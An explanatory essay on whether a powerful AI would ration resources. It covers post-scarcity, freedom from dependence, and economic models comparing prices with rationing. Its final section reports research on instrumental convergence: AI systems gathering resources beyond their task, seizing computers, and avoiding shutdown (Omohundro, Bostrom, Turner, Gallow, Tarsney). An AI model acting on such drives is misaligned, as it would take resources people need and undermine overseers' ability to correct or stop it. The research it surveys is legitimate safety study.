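# Would a powerful AI ration resources? Control of production and the aim of shared abundance

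## What the question means: scarcity, rationing and post-scarcity

Whether a powerful AI would ration resources is a question for both economics and AI safety research. The question arises if AI systems, and the robots they direct, come to do most of the work of farming, manufacturing, transport and care. Output might then be far larger than it is now, but someone or something would still have to decide who gets what, unless there were enough of everything for everyone. Some people expect roughly that kind of shared abundance. Others expect a machine, or the few people who own it, to decide how much everyone else gets.

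### The basic terms

Scarcity means that people want more of a thing than there is, so one use of it rules out another. If a hospital has one free bed and two patients who need it, the bed is scarce. Even common things can be scarce in some settings. A beach has enough air for everyone, but the air in a diver's tank is scarce because each breath leaves less for later.

Allocation is any process that settles who gets which resources. A landlord who lets a flat to the highest bidder allocates it by price, and a housing office that offers it to the family that has waited longest allocates it by queue. Rationing is a narrower term for allocation by fixed or assessed shares instead of by willingness to pay. A petrol station that limits each driver to twenty litres during a shortage rations by fixed share, and a transplant service that gives the next liver to the sickest patient rations by assessed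 share. A petrol station that doubles its price is not rationing in this sense, even though some drivers leave without petrol.

Markets are not necessarily kinder than rationing, even though "rationing" sounds grim. As O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, markets allocate by ability to pay, which is often very unequal. An AI that relied on markets instead of rationing could therefore leave many people with nothing.

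A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program can beat every grandmaster but do nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would outperform accountants, surgeons and grain traders alike. O'Neill and colleagues add that such a system could set its own goals, which would make it more than a very capable tool. The term has recently taken on a broader meaning as well. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order that has the US federal government use "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, spoke beside Trump that day and corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" in mid-sentence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*. The question of rationing concerns the older, narrower meaning.

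Alignment means making an AI pursue what somebody wants it to pursue, so anyone making a claim about alignment has to say whose wishes they mean. Suppose a supermarket manager tells an ordering program to cut waste, and it orders so little fresh food that the shelves are empty by noon. The program has followed the instruction but not the manager's intention. Suppose the manager fixes that, and the program then finds that profits rise if the cheap bread runs out early each day. It now serves the manager at the customers' expense. O'Neill and colleagues use a common definition of alignment, behaviour consistent with human intentions and values, which leaves open whose values count when people's interests conflict. They worry that developers who build AI inside an economy bent on endless growth will train it to pursue growth too.

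### From Keynes to Musk

The hope of ending scarcity is much older than computers. Its best-known modern statement is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes first gave it as a talk in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during a slump, when most readers expected things to get worse.

Keynes based his argument on compound growth. He estimated that in the four thousand years before 1700, the average person's standard of living was perhaps twice as high in the best periods as in others. Then capital began to accumulate and techniques began to improve. Capital that grows by 2 per cent a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century. Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

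More output does not by itself end scarcity, since wants can grow along with it. Keynes divided needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs would lift them above their neighbours, and Keynes allowed that these may be insatiable. But he thought a point might come, perhaps soon, when people had met their absolute needs well enough to prefer spending their energies on something else. So his claim that humanity could solve its "economic problem" within a century, given no important wars and no important rise in population, applied to the struggle for subsistence and not to rivalry between neighbours.

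People usually quote the essay for its fifteen-hour week. Keynes meant this more as a way to keep people content than as a forecast of how much work would still be necessary, though it is often quoted as one. He thought people had such a long habit of striving that they would need some work, and that three hours a day would spread the remaining work widely enough.

The weakness in this argument is its reliance on an average. Keynes supposed that everyone would be eight times better off "on the average", but he gave no mechanism by which the gains would reach each household. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains that followed, as Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* recounts.

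Musk has been making a bolder forecast for ten years, and *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) traces how it grew. In 2016 Musk thought automation would probably lead to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. By 2023 he was predicting a "universal high income", without explaining the difference. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports on an interview released in late September 2026, in which Musk doubted that money would matter at all and said that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. On 6 December he predicted a "universal epic income" in five to ten years.

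At the White House in September, Musk had also promised everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present had. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called back, in Stanciuc's account. Musk replied that jobs have always changed. Economists take the reporter's point seriously. Autor (2015) observes in *Paradox of Abundance* that new technology threatens people's welfare by adding to abundance rather than scarcity. Most people live by selling their labour, so a machine that makes labour plentiful can ruin them even as goods become more abundant.

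The podcaster Tim Pool asked Musk in December where the average person would get buying power. Musk answered that people could lease robots and would need no capital so long as the robots earned more than the lease cost. But if everyone can lease the same robots, competition will push what the robots earn down towards the price of the lease, leaving little profit.

Some economists doubt that AI will bring abundance. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, cites Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who estimates that AI will enlarge the economy by only about 1 percent by 2035. O'Neill and colleagues note that such low forecasts consider only models of roughly the GPT-4 generation, which dates from 2023. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what an economy run by much stronger systems could produce.

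### A weak sense and a strong one

The word "post-scarcity" covers the different predictions of Keynes and Musk. In the weak sense, everyone can have the basic goods of life at almost no cost. In the strong sense, nothing worth having is scarce. Aaron Benanav, a critic of the idea that automation will soon end work, describes the strong version in Jacobin's *Automation Isn't the Cause of Unemployment* (2023) as a world with so much of everything people want and need that the nature of the economy changes.

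Keynes forecast post-scarcity in the weak sense, with comfort added. Musk's forecast moves between the weak and strong senses. A high income is useful only where things have prices, so if money stops mattering, it is no better than a low one. In the December interview Musk also predicted a future currency measured in energy and mass. People would presumably use such a currency because there was not enough energy or mass for every purpose, so even this forecast stops short of the strong sense.

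Most careful uses of the term are close to the weak sense, in which the basics and most other goods cost little or nothing, while some things remain scarce, including positional goods, whose value depends on other people not having them. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a more extreme condition in which human effort is no longer needed for anything. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom regards post-scarcity and the end of work as features of "shallower" utopias, and worries about what people would live for once AI could do everything better. That is a problem about meaning, and a society could face it in full while people still competed for scarce goods such as beach houses.

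### What people hope for from abundance

The term "post-scarcity" usually combines three ideals: everyone has enough, no one is forced to work by need, and no one depends on another's favour. Even a very productive machine might not deliver all three.

A society that can produce plenty might still not provide enough for everyone. Peter Frase's essay *Four Futures* imagines that a company owns the patterns used by the *Star Trek* replicator, a device that makes any object at the press of a button. Captain Picard then has to pay a licence fee for each cup of Earl Grey. The tea costs almost nothing to make, but anyone who can't pay the fee goes without. Frase calls this "rentism". How much a society can produce is separate from whether it is equal or hierarchical, and Frase's book *Four Futures* (2016) gives a chapter to each of the four combinations of abundance or scarcity with equality or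 hierarchy.

The idea of freedom from forced work is older than the machines people now expect to provide it. *Necessity and Freedom*, PopMatters' extract from a 2020 book by Benanav, traces the idea from Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516 through Étienne Cabet to Karl Marx and Peter Kropotkin. These writers proposed to abolish private property and money and to share out the necessary work so that everyone had free time, without waiting for full automation. W.E.B. Du Bois later put the necessary work at three to six hours per person. Benanav doubted that full automation was coming. He may prove wrong, but that would not change the older view, in which post-scarcity is a way of organising people and better machines only make it easier.

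Dependence is the hardest of the three to see, because it can persist even when everyone has enough and no one is forced to work. In a hypothetical coastal town, one family owns the machines that grow the food, heat the houses and make the medicine. Every morning the machines leave a generous parcel at each door. The family has never missed a delivery, but it may stop anyone's parcel for any reason, without appeal, and the town has no other source of food. A resident who objects to the family's plan to close the harbour considers speaking at a meeting, but stays at home for fear of losing the parcels.

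Political philosophers have an old version of this case, in which a well-meaning master leaves his slaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses it to introduce a theory of liberty, associated above all with Philip Pettit, on which people are free to the extent that nobody holds arbitrary power over them, whether or not that power is used. Critics reply that this is just an indirect way of talking about security. If the family is reliably kind, the chance of losing a parcel is tiny, and it is hard to say what the residents lack. Pettit answers that a master with an exceptionally good character is still a master. The remedy is to reduce the power, which improving the holder's character does not do.

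Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to count dependence as a loss. In *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, Herington (2019) gives the example of people who depend on capricious landlords for their homes, and who seem badly off even if, by luck, they never lose them.

Much then depends on what makes power arbitrary, and republicans disagree about it. On a procedural account, power stops being arbitrary when effective, commonly known rules reliably control it. On a democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves. If the family bound itself to an unbreakable charter of deliveries, the residents would be free in this respect on the procedural account. On the democratic account, that would depend on whether they had any say in the charter. The same disagreement would arise over an AI that distributed goods by a fixed, public rule.

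### Three ways an AI could be in charge

Put an AI in charge of the town's machines, and quite different situations could lie behind the same parcels.

The AI may have taken control for its own ends. The standard example, retold by O'Neill and colleagues, is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only objective is to make paperclips and which converts all available matter, including people, into them. An AI with less absurd goals might keep supplying people, but only while doing so served those goals, since it could use the same resources for something else.

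The AI may instead obey a few owners, leaving everyone else dependent on them. O'Neill and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, who predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which will make a few people much richer and most people poorer. He blames capitalism for this, not AI.

Or people may have deliberately put the AI in charge of distribution because it could do calculations that human planners couldn't. Critics of central planning have long held that no office could compute a good plan for a whole economy. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that this limit might no longer apply once AI can do almost any intellectual task a person can. The parcels would then arrive under a public mandate, and the residents would want to know whether the rule for allocating them was good and whether they could still change it.

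Arguments about AI and abundance often conflate these situations, even though they need different remedies. Better methods for making an AI obey its operators guard against an AI that seizes control. But they do nothing for people who are not owners, and might leave them worse off, since owners with a perfectly obedient workforce need nobody else's cooperation. One situation can also turn into another over time. For example, an AI that the public appointed but can no longer dismiss is hard to distinguish from one that took power.

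Whether a powerful AI would ration resources depends on four questions. The first is whether anything stays scarce when machines do the work, because without scarcity there is nothing to ration. If something does stay scarce, the second question is who gains control of it. If control stays spread among many hands, no single AI or owner can set everyone's share. If control is concentrated, the third question is whether a central planner can allocate well or would produce things nobody wanted. If it can allocate well, the fourth question is what rule it should use to divide what there is. Even a planner that ran an economy without mistakes would have to decide whether an available hospital bed goes to the sicker patient or to the one who has waited longer.

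## What stays scarce when machines do the work, and when rationing beats prices

Automation makes goods cheaper by removing the cost of labour. Part of the price of a loaf pays a farmer, a miller, a driver and a baker, and part pays the people who built the tractor and the oven. If machines do all of that work, including building the machines, no stage requires wages. The price then covers only the wheat field, the fuel and the metal, plus whatever profit the machines' owners can charge.

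Software is the extreme case. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as capital that costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so one trained model can serve millions of people at small extra cost. But every running copy needs a chip and electricity, and two people can't use the same chip for different jobs at the same moment.

### Physical limits

Energy is the most useful limit to quantify, because plentiful energy can relieve many other shortages. With enough of it, machines can desalinate seawater, recover metals from scrap and mine poorer ores. People now use an average of roughly 19 terawatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts each.

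Even if fusion made energy almost free, using much more of it would warm the Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat and the planet can shed more heat only by getting warmer. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If people released another 1 per cent of that, or 1,200 terawatts, the planet's absolute temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or about 0.7°C, because the heat a body radiates grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would probably at least double that warming. Shared among 8.2 billion people, 1,200 terawatts is about 150 kilowatts each, some sixty times what they use now.

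That is a generous allowance, but it is finite. Energy use growing by 3 per cent a year would reach it in about 140 years, or in a little over 40 at 10 per cent. Building Musk's castles would also use it up quickly. Concrete takes roughly a megajoule per kilogram to make, so a castle containing 50,000 tonnes of it would take one person's entire allowance for more than ten years, or almost seven hundred years of one person's energy use at today's rate.

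Solar power largely avoids the heat problem, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but it needs land. Panels that average 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about 3,750 square metres to supply 150 kilowatts per person. The world has only about 1.8 hectares of land per person, including deserts and ice sheets, so panels for everyone would cover a fifth of it. Machines can build upwards, irrigate deserts and perhaps move some industry into space, but they can't give everyone a house in the same desirable place.

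Computing uses the same energy. A large AI chip uses about a kilowatt, so a person's present share of the world's energy would run two of them and leave almost nothing for heating or food. Factories can make more and better chips. But if AI can do almost any useful work, people will always have another use for a spare chip, so computing power could stay scarce long after bread and furniture become nearly free.

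Human attention is limited by the fixed number of hours people are awake. Machines may become better listeners than people, but someone who wants a particular person, or just any human being, to listen still needs some of those hours. On average, people can't receive more undivided attention from each other than they give.

### Goods that only some people can have

Some scarcity would persist even with unlimited energy and matter. The economist Fred Hirsch made this argument in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the idea of positional goods. Donald Hirsch's *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on* quotes the book's definition of them as things that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or that crowding spoils. The encyclopedia entry *positional economy* notes that however productive a country becomes, not everyone can be president of the company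 or have a ticket to the Super Bowl.

More output can even make this kind of scarcity worse. Fred Hirsch argues in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the book, that as people care more about distinction and exclusive access, each addition to output does less to give them what they want. The book's best-known image, which gives Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) its title, is of spectators who all stand on tiptoe and get tired without seeing any better. CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?* cites the economist Robert Frank on a consumers' "arms race", in which richer people use up a large share of national resources to stay ahead of one another. A contest to own the biggest castle could use up an energy allowance of any size.

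According to *Social Limits to Growth*, Tim Jackson's essay on Hirsch's book of the same name, Hirsch thought these limits were more immediate than the physical ones. The energy calculation supports this, since energy use could grow about sixtyfold before reaching the heat limit, while the best seats at the opera are already full. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that the supply of some goods is inherently limited but finds Hirsch needlessly gloomy. That criticism seems fair for holiday homes in the Hamptons, which people can live well without. It is less convincing when a positional good controls access to something more important, as a place at a leading university can control entry to a profession.

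So an allocator would still have to choose between selling scarce goods and rationing them. The better choice depends on the good and on who has the money.

### Weitzman's comparison

Prices let people who want a thing more buy more of it, whereas equal rations give too much to some and too little to others. But prices also let people with more money buy more, whether or not they need it. In his classic comparison, *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?* (1977), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which method is better at getting a good to the people with the greatest need for it, and found that the answer depends on how widely needs and incomes vary.

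The model has a fixed supply of one good, such as heating fuel, that averages x̄ units per person. At price p, each person buys

A − Bλp + ε

units. Here ε is the person's need for the good relative to the average, so its own average is 0. The term λ is how much an extra unit of money matters to the person. It averages 1 and is higher for poorer people. A and B are constants, and B sets how strongly price discourages buying.

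Weitzman defines the ideal share as x̄ + ε, the average amount adjusted only for need. This is what each person would buy if all incomes were equal. The loss from any other allocation is the average squared gap between what people get and their ideal share.

- With equal rations, everyone gets x̄, so each person's gap is ε. The average squared gap is the variance of ε.
- With prices, the price settles where average demand equals supply, so A − Bp = x̄. A person then buys x̄ + Bp(1 − λ) + ε, and the gap is Bp(1 − λ). The average squared gap is B²p² times the variance of λ.

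Equal rations therefore do better when the variance of ε is smaller than B²p² times the variance of λ, which is more likely when incomes vary a lot and needs vary little.

Take B = 1, p = 10, A = 30 and a supply of 20 units per person. Let the standard deviation of need be 3 and that of λ be 0.5. The loss is then 9 under rations and 100 × 0.25 = 25 under prices, so rations win. If fairer incomes cut the standard deviation of λ to 0.2, the loss under prices falls to 100 × 0.04 = 4, and prices win. Four equally common kinds of household produce exactly these numbers:

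| Household | Ideal share | Equal ration | Buys, unequal incomes | Buys, fairer incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, high need | 23 | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| Poorer, low need | 17 | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Richer, high need | 23 | 20 | 28 | 25 |
| Richer, low need | 17 | 20 | 22 | 19 |

When incomes are unequal, the richer household with a warm house buys more fuel than the poorer one with a cold house. The household in the cold house would buy more if incomes were fairer.

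Weitzman notes that a higher market-clearing price also strengthens the case for rationing, because differences in income then matter more. Automation can weaken that case by raising supply and lowering the price. With the unequal incomes above, the two losses are equal at a price of 6, which corresponds to a supply of 24 units per person. If machines raised supply above 24, prices would do better than rationing even if incomes stayed just as unequal. At 30 units the price would be zero, and everyone could take what they wanted.

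Machines can't increase the supply of seafront land as they can the supply of manufactured goods, so its price need not fall. And if automation ruins people who live by selling their labour, as Autor feared, the variance of λ will grow. The case for rationing would then weaken for manufactured goods, as they became cheap, but strengthen for goods whose supply machines couldn't increase.

The model is limited to goods whose fair distribution a society values for its own sake, such as basic food, shelter, medical care and legal aid. It also leaves out the money that buyers pay, although Weitzman warns that the use of this revenue "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". The core result is fairly robust, however. Weitzman's 1974 draft measured welfare differently, by the benefit people get from the good, and its comparison was the same apart from a constant factor.

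An allocator could apply the test using only sales records matched to incomes, without examining each person's needs. Weitzman shows that prices do better when twice the variance of demand among people with the same income exceeds the variance of demand in the whole population. But this shortcut assumes that need and income are unrelated. If poorer people tend to need more of the good, as they may with medicine, their greater need partly hides how much poverty limits what they buy, and the shortcut makes prices look better than they are.

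### If the allocator can see need

Weitzman ruled out the ideal allocation because governments usually lack the information, authority or inclination to identify each person's type. An AI with access to medical records, heating data and household budgets might have that information. It could then give the cold households 23 units and the warm ones 17, with no loss. This would still be rationing, but according to assessed need instead of in equal shares.

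Rationing by an AI could beat prices even if the AI predicted need imperfectly. If it rations by its best prediction of need, the loss is the variance in need that it fails to predict. In the example with fairer incomes, prices have a loss of 4 and equal rations a loss of 9, so assessed rations would beat prices once the AI could predict more than five-ninths of the variance in need.

The same formula also allows a less intrusive way to reach the ideal. If money mattered equally to everyone, the variance of λ would be zero, and prices would give each person the ideal share without the allocator knowing anyone's need. It would have to know about people's finances, but not whether they were ill or how warm they kept the bedroom. Financial information would not always be enough, because a person with an expensive illness has less to spend on everything else than a healthy person with the same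 income. Still, an allocator that can observe incomes and pay out cash has much less reason to inspect people's lives.

Inspection is hard to avoid under assessed rationing, because people have a reason to exaggerate. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, point out that if an office promises better terms to everyone who expects a low future income, everyone will claim to expect one. The AI would have to check claims against evidence that people can't easily fake, which means watching them. It might also have to monitor private purchases to stop people from buying more of a good than their subsidised share. Kang and Watt (2026), in *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution*, study programmes that supply a good cheaply to people in need. Where the people in greatest need want less of the good than others do, as in their example of housing, letting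 recipients buy more privately attracts better-off people to the subsidised supply and weakens the targeting.

An allocator can limit how many claims it checks. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes results on allocation when claims take resources to verify. In these results, the best procedure is roughly to give the good to one favoured person by default and investigate only if somebody else makes a claim above a set threshold. Most people then keep their privacy, but the default recipient has an advantage.

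Assessed rationing also gives power to whoever runs it, and that problem is harder to reduce. Equal rations and posted prices don't require an official to judge any particular person. An assessed share depends on a judgement about one household, and whoever controls that judgement can lower the share. In the town where one family's machines supply every parcel, a resident would have a new reason to stay away from the meeting about the harbour, because the family could shrink their parcel in retaliation and pass it off as an honest reassessment. Even a benevolent allocator should count this risk against assessed rationing, since it can't guarantee who will control the system later.

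### Distorting a market on purpose

Many designs combine market prices with rationing. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, asked which design is best for a planner who wants to help poorer people but can't tell who they are. In their model, buyers and sellers differ in how much they value the good and how much they value money.

"Redistribution through Markets" finds two reasons to depart from the ordinary market price. The first applies when sellers as a group are poorer than buyers. The planner should then charge buyers more than it pays sellers and divide the difference equally among the sellers. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research gives the example of a ride-hailing company that uses the gap between fares and drivers' pay to fund insurance for all its drivers. The second reason applies when there are both rich and poor people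 among the buyers, or among the sellers, and their behaviour shows who is poor. It may then be best to control the price, even though this leads to rationing.

Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, gives a simple version in which "a lot of inequality" has an exact meaning. Suppose people want one house each, and the most that each would pay, r, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let w(r) be the value to society of giving one unit of money to a person who would pay r, with an average of 1, so that it is higher for people the planner especially wants to help. All revenue goes back to the population in equal payments. After allowing for the effect on what everyone pays, the social value of housing a person at r is

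V(r) = ∫ᵣ¹ w(t) dt + 2r − 1,

and its slope is 2 − w(r).

If w(r) never exceeds 2, V never falls as r rises, so the planner wants the houses to go to the people who would pay most, and a single price achieves that. Where w(r) is above 2, V falls, and the planner would prefer to house people who would pay a little less. It can't do so directly, because those who would pay more could pretend they wouldn't. Its best option may be to offer two deals, a high price for a guaranteed house and a low price for a chance of one. People with plenty of money choose the guarantee, and their payments help fund the discount for the rest. Whether the second deal is worth offering also depends on how many houses are worth building.

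In this model, a planner should consider rationing only when what people would pay for a good identifies a group whose need for money is more than twice the average. Whether it does depends on the good. Akbarpour and colleagues compare two people who would pay $500,000 and $50,000 for the same attractive house with two who would pay $10 and $1 for a film ticket. The low offer for the house probably comes from someone poorer, while the low offer for the ticket probably comes from someone who doesn't care for the film. Rationing might therefore help with houses but would be pointless with film tickets.

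Better information can favour prices here too. If the planner can identify poorer people directly, it learns little more from what they would pay, and it can sell the good and give them the money. Akbarpour and colleagues find that free provision to a whole group is never best when the planner can pay cash to that group. Their worked example allows cash payments and values revenue as much as the same amount of money given to an average member of the group. In that example, the planner never allocates more than about a fifth of the goods at random, however unequal the group is.

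One objection to rationing is that a government should tax incomes and leave markets alone. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is right under three conditions: people's tastes don't affect how much they value extra income, don't affect how much society wants to help them, and are unrelated to their earning ability. If any of these conditions fails, intervening in a market can improve on even the best income tax. Medical care is an obvious case, because people who buy a lot of it may be rich or ill. But in these models a government can tax high earners only so far before they stop working. If machines did the work, that constraint would matter much less, and larger cash payments might achieve much of what rationing does now.

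### When a benevolent allocator would ration

A benevolent allocator would usually sell goods that machines can make more of, or give them away once they cost almost nothing, because rationing them risks keeping them scarce. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, objects that non-price schemes treat goods "like manna from heaven", when the way people allocate a good affects how much of it they produce. This argument is strong for chips but weak for land such as seafront, because its supply can't grow when the price rises.

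A powerful AI would ration necessities that are in short supply while incomes remain very unequal. Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) observes that little harm follows if only rich people can afford designer handbags, but unequal access to food, water or housing can do enormous harm when there isn't clearly enough. Speed also matters, and Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing* blames American states for arguing so long about fair shares of Covid-19 vaccines that they delayed the rollout and caused deaths. That supports agreeing on a simple rule in advance more than selling vaccines to the highest bidder, since a crude ration is also quick.

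For energy, a mix of rationing and prices looks better than either alone. *A market-design response to the European energy crisis* (2023) proposes a low price for each household's use up to a threshold and a higher price above it. Everyone can then afford to heat a room, and anyone who wants to heat a large house pays more. Needs for hospital beds and donated livers differ sharply, and equal shares would be useless, so the allocator would have to assess need and accept the loss of privacy.

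A powerful AI would have the least reason to ration positional goods, such as seafront houses. If incomes were reasonably equal, it could auction the houses and divide the proceeds among everyone, including the losing bidders. If incomes were very unequal and it couldn't change them, a lottery would at least give poorer people a chance of living by the sea.

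## Why an AI might gather resources it was never asked to gather

A benevolent allocator would use prices, rations or lotteries to divide resources. But an AI with a different job could also change everyone's share by using up land, energy or chips. Suppose a water company tells an AI to keep a reservoir full. More pumps, more electricity to run them and more computing power to forecast rain would all help. The towns downstream want the same electricity and water, so the AI's instructions give it a reason to compete with them, even though the company never told it to.

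Researchers call the general form of this idea instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal, as when people pursue money to buy things. The claim is that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same few instrumental goals, including gathering resources.

### From any goal to more resources

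The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI might gather resources it was never asked to gather. His later text *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a robot built to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run, and it would play better if it had money for chess books and tutors. Its harmless aim therefore gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because getting resources early lets it use them for longer and keep others from using them.

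Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the argument more fully. In outline, it runs like this:

1. An AI could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, nobody can count on a system to care about people just because it is very intelligent.
2. Matter, energy and computing power would help with almost any of those goals.
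3. An intelligent agent will notice this, so it is likely to pursue such resources when the benefit exceeds the cost.
4. Advanced technology makes resources cheaper to obtain and gives them more uses, so the agent may never reach a point where it has enough.
5. Some of the resources within its reach are ones that people need, and people might also try to stop it.

The least obvious claim is that an agent would never have enough. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside and the agent has no better use for the resources, it has no reason to stop. Similarly, an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend it. So even an agent with satiable preferences, which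 gains less and less from further resources, has no firm limit on how much it would gather when gathering has no downside.

Gathering resources usually takes effort, and Bostrom allows that an agent without easy ways to obtain or use them may not find it worthwhile to gather more. The same may be true of an agent with equally powerful rivals, especially if those rivals have already taken what was available.

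Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and we wouldn't call that a drive. An AI doesn't have to be greedy, or even have ends of its own, to have a reason to gather resources. If it faithfully served a few owners, it would have the same reason to gather resources on their behalf.

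### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the vague phrase "almost any goal" an exact meaning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and gets a reward that depends on the state. A goal in this model is a list of rewards, one for each state. They asked which actions would be best for most of the possible lists, so they didn't have to guess which goal an AI would have.

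Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button leads to one end state, where the agent stays forever. The right button leads to a junction, where the agent can choose any of three other end states. If the rewards of the four end states are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The right button gives access to three of the four, so it is the best choice three times in four.

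That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The rewards are independent, come from the same distribution and never tie.
- Only the end state matters. Neither button costs more than the other, and the agent doesn't mind the extra step at the junction.
- The agent knows where each button leads and always chooses the best option.
- Four end states is the right way to divide up the possible outcomes.

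The theorems that Turner and colleagues proved count the ways to rearrange rewards instead of relying on random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and the right button is best in 18 of them. More generally, suppose the futures that one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of the futures that another action leaves open. Then, under some conditions on how the states connect, "most" goals favour the first action, meaning that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour it as favour the second.

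They also define power, as the average reward an agent could obtain if it did as well as possible from where it is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and R(s) is the reward for being in it, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. V* is the largest total reward the agent can get from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and E is an average over the possible goals. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, an agent in the left end state has a power of 1/2, because it gets whatever reward is there. An agent at the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

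Shutdown is like the left button because an agent that is off can't go anywhere else. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, an agent that maximises its average reward over time does best by avoiding shutdown when it could settle in several other states instead. This holds in Pac-Man, for instance, even though most possible goals have nothing to do with the score.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) conjectures, but does not prove, that very patient agents gather resources. It also leaves open when one agent's pursuit of power takes power away from others. The conjecture is plausible because an agent with three times the budget can usually do everything the smaller budget allowed and more. Real AI systems don't always choose the best action, but this matters less than it might seem, because *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends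 the earlier paper's result about power-seeking to a much wider class of decision-makers, roughly those whose choices somebody could redirect by giving them a different goal.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue resources just because they would help it. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

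One reply is that a superintelligence could gather resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want. Anyone who assumes the downsides would be small is therefore assuming something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open.

The example of the two buttons can show how much costs matter. Let the rewards again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the right button cost an amount c. The chance that it is still the better choice is

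3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

The chance that taking the extra resources is the better choice is 65 per cent if taking them carries a penalty of 0.1, and about 27 per cent if the penalty is 0.5. At a penalty of about 0.25 the chance is 50 per cent, so having three options no longer gives an advantage. Whether an AI would have reason to take extra resources therefore depends on both how useful they would be and how much trouble taking them would cause.

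Gallow also asks what an agent would do if its desires were completely random. In a single decision between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, it slightly favours actions that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds that the agent tends to keep its present desires and to choose actions that allow more choices later, but finds no general tendency to gather resources.

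But comparing actions in pairs can be misleading. Suppose an AI has ten possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with buying land. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten begins with buying land. When a critic argued online that most agents with random desires would gather power early and use it later, Gallow expressed no confidence either way.

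The disagreement is partly about which plans to count. In the two-button example, the right button has an advantage because the agent cares only about where it ends up. Gallow thinks a real agent could also care about how it gets there. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize other people's computers. If an agent's goals can cover every detail of its conduct, then ending up with more resources doesn't automatically make a plan better.

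### How much power, and at what price

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original argument. It defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in roughly this way, because they help with whatever the agent is trying to do.

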